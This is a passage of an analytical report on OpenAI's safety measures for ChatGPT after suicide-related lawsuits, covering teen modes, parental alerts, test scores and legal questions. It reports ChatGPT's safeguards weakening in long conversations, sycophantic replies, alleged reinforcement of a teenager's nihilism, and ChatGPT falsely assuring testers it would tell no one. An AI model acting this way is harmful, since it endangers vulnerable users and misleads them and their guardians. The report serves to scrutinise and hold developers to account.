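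Altman acknowledged that asking adults for identity documents compromised their privacy but argued that it was worthwhile. The system also analyses the behaviour of adults who are never asked to verify their age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, but it does not show the verification option to accounts it already treats as adult. Those users can email the company to object, but they appear to have no simple way to turn age prediction off themselves.

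OpenAI also had a commercial reason to distinguish adults from minors. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* describes the system as a way both to protect children and to offer adults erotic conversations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan for erotic conversations in January, partly because minors would find ways around the restrictions. OpenAI postponed the plan indefinitely in March.

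Age prediction changes which rules ChatGPT is supposed to follow. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate teen experience, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to users the system estimates are under 18. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that teenagers get more frequent break reminders.

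If ChatGPT follows these rules, fewer teenagers may become attached enough to talk to it for months. But making the rules stricter does not make it better at following them after two hundred turns.

### Trusted Contact for adults

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to contact a user's friend or relative. It began offering this to adults on 7 May 2026. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, a user nominates one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

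The alert works much like the one for parents, but the user learns about it first. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then decide whether the concern is serious enough to notify the contact. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour.

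OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in ChatGPT, saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asking them to check in. The message links to expert advice on difficult conversations. It includes no details or transcript, so the contact may know that something is wrong without knowing how urgent it is.

Warning the user before notifying their trusted contact respects their choice and may persuade them to call the contact themselves. It may also lead someone who does not want help to stop typing or remove the contact. OpenAI did not say whether it would still notify a contact whom the user removed during the review.

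Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, supported the feature, saying that social connection protects people under emotional strain. He argued that choosing someone in advance makes it easier for people to seek support when they need it. But the user has to enrol before the crisis, and someone who has come to rely on ChatGPT instead of other people may have no contact they want to name.

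The feature is also limited to self-harm, so it would probably not have helped someone in Allan Brooks's position.

### The 120-day plan

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI previewed its work for the next 120 days, which ended on 31 December. It said it would try to launch as many of the improvements as possible that year. Most of the plan had no firm deadline, so launching a feature later did not necessarily break a promise.

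| Promise or area of work on 2 September 2025 | What OpenAI delivered |
|---|---|
| Share more about its expert council on well-being | A council of eight in October 2025 |
| Add clinicians to a network of more than 250 physicians | Nearly 300 physicians and psychologists by 27 October 2025 |
| Send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models "soon" | Testing under way by late September 2025 |
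| Linked accounts, teen rules and distress alerts within a month | 29 September 2025 |
| Let parents disable memory and chat history within a month | A memory setting on 29 September 2025; no chat history setting listed then or in October 2026 |
| Extend help to more people in crisis | Retraining on psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, released on 3 October 2025 |
| Make emergency services and experts easier to reach | Local crisis lines, but no one-click emergency calls or therapist network among the safeguards OpenAI listed in May 2026 |
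| Connect users with trusted contacts | Alerts to parents on 29 September 2025; Trusted Contact for adults on 7 May 2026 |

OpenAI's firmest deadline was for parental controls, and it delivered almost all of them on time. It released Trusted Contact more than four months after the period covered by its 2 September plan ended. Age prediction was not in that plan, and its rollout began 20 days after the period ended.

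The plan's four focus areas also omitted the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI had admitted a week earlier. OpenAI published test results on that problem in October, but most of the commitments with dates concerned families.

Regulators had some influence on these changes. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the parental controls, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how AI chatbots affect children. OpenAI did not say that any law required the controls.

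### Evidence on use and alerts

There appears to be no public figure for how many teenagers have linked accounts or how many adults have named a trusted contact. Common Sense Media argued in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, based on experience with social media, that parental controls fail to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen experience, but no one receives an alert about them.

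OpenAI published one figure that bears on long sessions. According to Engadget, the company said in October 2026 that fewer than 2 per cent of teenage users had spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. With 100 million users under 18, that could be up to 2 million people. The figure also leaves out anyone who returns to the same conversation for half an hour every night.

Zhu's early test of the parental controls for the Family Online Safety Institute, *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, used a simulated teen account and found weak age checks, delays before restrictions took effect and exposure to risky content. Movieguide, a family media site, reported that alerts sometimes came up to 24 hours late or not at all, but its account is second-hand and so weaker evidence than a documented test.

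Common Sense Media, which had helped OpenAI develop the controls, carried out a much larger test in 2026. One of its directors had called the controls a good starting point. In October, its Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which reported on more than 4,000 prompts and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. The institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the company.

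The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the testers received two alerts in a set of 450 prompts, and no more as the sensitive conversations continued. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said ChatGPT also told the testers it would not tell anyone about their conversations. That assurance could be false for a teenager with a linked account.

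The dedicated test on new accounts is better evidence of a failure than the two alerts in 450 prompts, because its messages were explicit and no alert came. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, which is a lower bar than alerting a parent, and one alert could reasonably cover several messages, so the other 448 prompts should not all be counted as misses.

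OpenAI disputed that result. After the tests, it told the institute that a new link can take several hours to become active because the company has to check that it is connecting a teenager to the right adult, and that alerts should then arrive within an hour. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. OpenAI also suggested to Engadget that a technical fault might have delayed messages. Even if the linking delay explains most of the failures, a parent who sets up the controls because a child is already in crisis could miss alerts during those first hours.

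Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports four alerts across the broader testing, all from accounts with longer conversation histories. The institute concluded that alerts depend on both an account's history and how serious the messages are. If so, the system may be better at detecting risk that builds up over time than at detecting a first disclosure. But the older accounts had probably also been linked for longer, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of conversation history from that of time since linking.

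The same assessment tested whether teen mode improved ChatGPT's replies. Among prompts that called for a crisis response, the share that received a hotline number fell from 33 per cent before the August launch to 23 per cent afterwards. References to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, during the first round of testing, so the new teen rules may not have caused the decline. The testers also found some replies they wanted teenagers to receive, including one that recognised a medical emergency and told the user to involve their mother.

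### The Habib complaint

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their complaint concerns a period when parental controls had been available for months and OpenAI had begun to roll out age prediction. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) sets out their allegations, which no court has tested.

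The family says Mathias had used ChatGPT occasionally for almost three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he asked it about Stoicism. Over the next three months, his parents allege, ChatGPT led him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, despite having information that he was 15.

Mathias's family says that at about 2.10 a.m. on 30 March he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. They say OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, and he died 23 days later. Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems.

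Neither LBCI's report nor the lawyers' press release mentions whether his ChatGPT account was linked to a parent's. If it was, the allegation implies that OpenAI should have sent an alert but did not, unless its system or reviewers judged the message less serious than the family does. If it was not, OpenAI had no parent to notify, even if its system had identified him as a minor and detected the danger.

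The second possibility would mean that OpenAI built less than Altman promised. In September 2025, he wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact their parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. He did not limit this to linked accounts, but the alerts that OpenAI launched two weeks later worked only if the parent and the teenager had both agreed to link theirs.

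The family alleges that the danger grew over three months of philosophical discussion, in which case an alert on 30 March would also have come late. A system searching for signs of self-harm might not have recognised much of that discussion as acute distress. A parent could have intervened after the alert, but safety in the earlier conversations would have depended on the model's judgement.

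## How far the earlier safety claims were revised

Since August 2025, OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT, sent sensitive messages to different models, and added alerts for parents and friends. None of these changes required it to revise its earlier safety claims.

OpenAI could revise those claims in four ways. It could correct a published document, for instance by adding a note to an old system card. It could change the test behind a claim, or change its conclusion about how safe a model is. It could also change the result a model must achieve before release. A company can make one of these changes without the others, for example by adopting a harder test but still releasing a model that scores poorly on it.

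### Corrections to the old system cards

OpenAI appears to have made no public amendment to the GPT-4o or GPT-5 system card on self-harm in long conversations. The only hint of a change comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Its page *OpenAI · GPT-4o System Card (PDF)* (2026) lists the GPT-4o card as last updated on 5 March 2026, 19 months after OpenAI published it, without describing the change, which may have been trivial.

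Someone who reads only the GPT-4o card will not learn that OpenAI later found this kind of test uninformative, or that it admitted its safeguards weaken in long conversations. A short note would tell them. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had nothing to correct, since the card's perfect self-harm score may be accurate for the test it ran.

OpenAI does add such notes to newer cards. Within four weeks of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, OpenAI had listed six changes in a public log. It corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up a test incorrectly, and it expanded a warning that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting. The warning was about tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions, but it would apply equally to GPT-4o's perfect score.

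OpenAI came closer to correcting the GPT-5 system card. Its October 2025 addendum adds new self-harm scores but leaves the original text in place and does not discuss conversation length.

### New tests and changed conclusions

The addendum is nevertheless the strongest evidence that OpenAI revised its claims. In it, OpenAI published poor scores on emotional reliance and mental health for the August version of GPT-5, which it had tested after release. On 26 August, OpenAI had written that GPT-5 showed "meaningful improvements" in mental health emergencies. That may have been true compared with GPT-4o, but the October scores gave a much worse picture of how the model handled difficult cases.

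OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card, 19 days before the Raines sued, that it was working on better benchmarks for distress, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the new tests. In October it made a broader commitment to include the two new subjects in its standard tests for future models, and it did so two weeks later with GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, published on 3 March 2026, introduced the simulated conversations, which OpenAI said can reveal problems "that may only emerge over the course of long exchanges". This is close to the August admission and is a reason to report early and late replies separately. Yet the cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant do not break down their self-harm results by conversation length. *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations*, a study by outside researchers, used a turn-by-turn analysis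 to find changes mid-conversation that an overall score would have hidden.

Frequent changes to the tests also make older claims harder to check. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on simulated self-harm conversations in its own card, 0.924 in the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.816 in the August card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, so these figures do not show that the model became less safe. For the same reason, scores from successive cards cannot show whether ChatGPT has improved since August 2025. Only comparisons within a single card are reliable, and those usually cover just a few models.

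OpenAI has changed its conclusions about long conversations several times in blog posts. In August 2025 it admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in them, and in October it claimed over 95 per cent reliability. In May 2026 it reported large gains on a harder test but called recognising risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". It has not withdrawn the August statement or said that the problem is solved.

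### Whether a poor result can stop a release

After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. It then added the new mental health tests to its pre-deployment safety review. In principle, a poor result can therefore influence the decision to release a model. OpenAI may have held back versions that the public never saw.

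OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant even though it acknowledged in March 2026 that the model did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant, in both fixed and simulated conversations. It said two other declines had low statistical significance but did not say this about the decline on self-harm. It also said it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm during online experiments. OpenAI gave the same reassurance with GPT-5.5 Instant in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in August, although such measurements are imprecise.

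Comparing each model mainly with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. In the March card, GPT-5.3 Instant gave unsafe replies to 8.9 per cent of simulated self-harm messages, compared with 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant. In the May card, the rates were 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant, 7.6 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant and 8.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI fairly described GPT-5.5 Instant as "largely comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant, but both models' rates were more than three times that of GPT-5.2 Instant.

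OpenAI wrote in the May card that its tests are meant to ensure that a model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it did not publish that bar. Without a minimum score, an outsider cannot tell whether 0.913 on self-harm passed comfortably or narrowly, or whether the bar changed.

OpenAI has clearer rules for other dangers. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, it did not allow its own staff to use Astra widely until the model had passed new tests of whether it stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, also requires safeguards for models that reach certain capability levels.

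That framework does not cover the harm OpenAI described in August 2025. The GPT-5.5 Instant card uses it to assess biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reports self-harm results in a separate section. The April 2025 version of the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One suicide falls far below that threshold. Separate deaths among hundreds of millions of users could in principle add up to it, but the framework covers dangerous new capabilities, not failures of behaviour such as a harmful reply to a suicidal user. OpenAI could reasonably keep self-harm out of the framework and still set a binding standard for it elsewhere.

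OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that models working alone for long periods became worse at remembering instructions. According to the paper, the company paused internal access to one such model, built tests from its failures and retrained it before restoring limited access. This problem is different from losing a trained refusal, but OpenAI also responded to it differently. It took the model out of use while it worked on a fix, whereas it kept GPT-4o available to paying ChatGPT users for more than five months after the August 2025 statement.

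The table summarises the main revisions.

| Earlier claim | What OpenAI said later | Kind of revision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scored 1.0 on requests for self-harm instructions (August 2024) | The older type of test no longer gave a useful signal (August 2025) | Changed test | Strong for the change of test; no known correction to the GPT-4o card |
| GPT-4o's failures to recognise delusion or dependency were rare (4 August 2025) | ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations (26 August 2025) | Changed conclusion, extended to a wider problem | An explicit admission, but no failure rate |
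| GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies (August 2025) | August's GPT-5 failed almost three-quarters of a new mental health test (October 2025) | Changed test and, by implication, changed conclusion | Strong; OpenAI published the scores in an addendum |
| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations (August 2025) | Reliability exceeded 95% (October 2025); recognising gradual risk remained difficult (May 2026) | Changed conclusion | Weak; no scores for early and late replies |
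| Problems with behaviour can block a release (May 2025) | New tests joined the safety review (October 2025), but models with lower self-harm scores still reached users (2026) | Partly changed rule for release | Mixed; no published minimum score |
| The Preparedness Framework deals with severe risks from new capabilities | OpenAI still reported self-harm separately (May 2026) | No revision | Clear from the categories in the GPT-5.5 Instant card |

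### Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said this was because the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. ChatGPT would have more personality and fulfil some requests it had previously blocked.

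Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, was sceptical of the speed of the claimed fix, which came only 42 days into the 120-day plan OpenAI had announced on 2 September. Keegan also noted that the company wanted ChatGPT to behave more like "what people liked about 4o", the model at the centre of the lawsuits.

Altman's statement is compatible with the August one if "mitigate" means "reduce". OpenAI had updated GPT-5 eleven days before Altman's statement, and the results it published on 27 October are evidence of a substantial improvement. They don't show that it was safe to relax restrictions "in most cases", as Altman said, because the updated model still failed some of the difficult self-harm tests. Altman also announced his conclusion almost two weeks before OpenAI released the evidence.

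### The defence in the Raine case

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November. It argued that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron reports further arguments from the filing. OpenAI says Adam wrote that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse. It argues that he misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide or self-harm. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI cited a provision limiting its liability, in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

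The count of more than 100 referrals fits the August statement, since ChatGPT could reply correctly many times and still fail seriously later. If there were close to 100 referrals, and each answered a different one of the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged, about a quarter of the flagged messages received a referral. Some of the rest may not have needed one, but others may have needed one and received a harmful reply instead.

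The order of the referrals would be more informative because it would show whether they became rarer as Adam's messages became more serious. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, in a statement quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

The public may eventually be able to check more of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the Raines of quoting selectively from the chats and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material it made public. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI added that the family wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

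OpenAI can also deny causing Adam's death without contradicting its August post, which described a general weakness and did not mention him. A safeguard may fail in a conversation without causing what follows. But under California law, a defendant's conduct usually only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not by themselves clear OpenAI of liability, although courts sometimes treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

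The misuse argument is harder to reconcile with the August statement. In the filing, OpenAI describes Adam's use as possibly "unforeseeable", among other things, but in August it had described how it trains its models to respond to suicidal users. In California, misuse is generally a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI can still argue that Adam broke its terms, but it had foreseen that suicidal people would use ChatGPT. Edelson made the related objection that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

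### The reply that the model has been retired

In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who had died by suicide in July 2025. Hamit (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the situation heartbreaking and said Alice's conversations with ChatGPT took place on an older version that was no longer available. OpenAI later said much the same about the case of Bowen Wan.

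This point is relevant to the risk to current users, and the retrained models did score much better than GPT-4o or the first version of GPT-5 on several tests. But it does not answer whether the older version was defective when Alice used it. Retiring GPT-4o also removed only one model with the weakness and did not show that its successors are free of it. OpenAI's August statement did not limit the weakness to one model, and its October 2025 chart implies that GPT-5 shared it.

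The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match its makers' intentions closely enough. If OpenAI agrees, retiring the model was sensible, but the remark supports the families' claim that the model was unsafe while they used it.

### How California courts may treat the repairs and the statement

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code prevents plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence. Without such a rule, a company might delay fixing a dangerous product because the fix could count against it. The Raines cannot normally use OpenAI's later introduction of parental controls to argue to a jury that it was negligent. They may be able to mention the controls for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by OpenAI that such a feature was not feasible.

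In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products, reasoning that a mass producer would not leave a defect in place and risk more lawsuits just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. It later took the same approach to strict liability for failure to warn. The Raines have brought both strict liability and negligence claims, so a judge might let jurors consider OpenAI's changes when they decide whether ChatGPT was defective but tell them to ignore the changes when they decide whether the company was negligent.

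This makes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service more important. If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims, which give them the easiest way to show a jury the later safeguards. The rule is stricter in federal court, where Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes later repairs as proof of a defect or of the need for a warning. The estate of Suzanne Adams's son is suing in federal court, so it may be unable to use evidence that families in the state proceeding could use.

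The date of each death matters too, because these rules exclude only changes made after the harm. Adam and Alice died before OpenAI's August statement and the safeguards that followed. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and retrained ChatGPT, so his parents can cite those measures as evidence of what the company could do at the time.

In California, plaintiffs can use a company's own statements as evidence against it more easily than its repairs. Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true, but make an exception when a plaintiff uses a defendant's statement against it. OpenAI published the August post in its own name, so the company would have difficulty getting the post excluded as hearsay. A remark by an individual developer would be harder to use unless the company had authorised that person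 to speak for it.

OpenAI could object that the post also promises to strengthen the safeguards, and that the court should exclude at least that part from the negligence claims. A judge could treat that promise separately from the sentence about safeguards becoming less reliable, which describes a fault rather than a remedy. The judge could also exclude the passage if it was more likely to prejudice the jury than to help them.

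Even if a jury sees the post, it proves only that OpenAI knew of the weakness by 26 August 2025, four months after Adam's death. The phrase "We have learned over time" suggests OpenAI knew earlier, and the Raines could use pretrial discovery to look for dated internal tests or reports. For their strict liability claim, they may not need to prove that OpenAI actually knew of the risk. Under California law, the test is whether the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the maker distributed the product. The 2024 finding that Llama 2 drifted from its assigned personality may help them, although it did not concern safety training.

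For deaths after August 2025, the statement is much stronger evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. It could also help OpenAI, because the company could say it had told the public. The families would probably reply that a paragraph in a blog post does not warn a teenager or a parent who never reads it.

### How other complaints use OpenAI's words

The Raines have not centred their case on the August statement, and they call its account of degradation a distraction. This is a reasonable strategy, since an unintended technical weakness sounds less blameworthy than a deliberate change to the rules.

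In their complaint for Michael Lines, Tech Justice Law's lawyers cite another OpenAI post as an admission, quoting the company's acknowledgement after the sycophantic update that GPT-4o had become too supportive and insincere. The quotation helps to show that OpenAI recognised a fault in the model's manner, but the update came in late April 2025, about a month after Lines tried to end his life.

Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* describes a pattern that resembles OpenAI's example. ChatGPT allegedly gave Alice appropriate advice, including a crisis line, when she mentioned suicidal thoughts in March 2024, but harmful replies the following year. The complaint attributes the change to OpenAI's updates, not to the length of any conversation. It also refers to several separately titled chats, which makes degradation within one conversation a less obvious explanation. If the updates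 were responsible, the fault would lie in changes OpenAI chose to make, and better safeguards for long chats would not have been enough to fix it.

Carrier wants the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm and display clear warnings. Ending these conversations would prevent safeguards from weakening over hours of talk about suicide, but it would also cut off people looking for support.

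### What regulators have asked for

Regulators can demand evidence that OpenAI has not published. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. OpenAI's answers could include test results broken down by conversation length, but they do not appear to be public.

Florida had also sued OpenAI by June 2026. Hamit reports that the state accuses the company of harming minors by giving them information about self-harm, and of failing to flag conversations involving school shooters. The eight states that announced actions in October can also seek internal documents through the courts.

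California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. It is debatable whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under the law. If it does, the number OpenAI reports would not include dangerous answers, and neither does its figure of more than 100 referrals for Adam.

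### Three interpretations of OpenAI's conduct

The families can argue that OpenAI knew about a defect and admitted it too late. Before Adam died, the company never warned parents that ChatGPT might become less safe as a conversation went on. The families would not need to prove for this argument that OpenAI deliberately hid the problem, but they would need to show when it learned of the weakness or could have learned of it, which no public document establishes.

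The best argument in OpenAI's favor is that it disclosed a weakness before anyone forced it to, then measured and reduced it. It designed tests that would be difficult for its models and published scores that reflected badly on a recently released one. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes simulations of extended conversations as a further way to find risks, and the company reported declines on those tests even when they were embarrassing. A company interested only in its reputation could have kept publishing near-perfect scores from the old test. The argument is weaker for long conversations, where measured improvement is much less clear than it is for distress in general.

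Outside critics can argue that OpenAI changed its products more than its claims. It added parental controls, safety summaries and trusted contacts to ChatGPT, but apparently added no note to the old system cards. Before OpenAI had published its results, Altman declared the serious problems mitigated. In February 2026 the company reported "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls but gave no figures. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found no improvement in that model's scores on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and noted that the tests check only whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies.

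The critics underestimate the October addendum, which changed how OpenAI described a model it had already released. They have a stronger case about long conversations. OpenAI's August 2025 admission remains its clearest statement on the subject, and the company has never published the failure rates by conversation length that would show how serious the problem was or how much of it remains.
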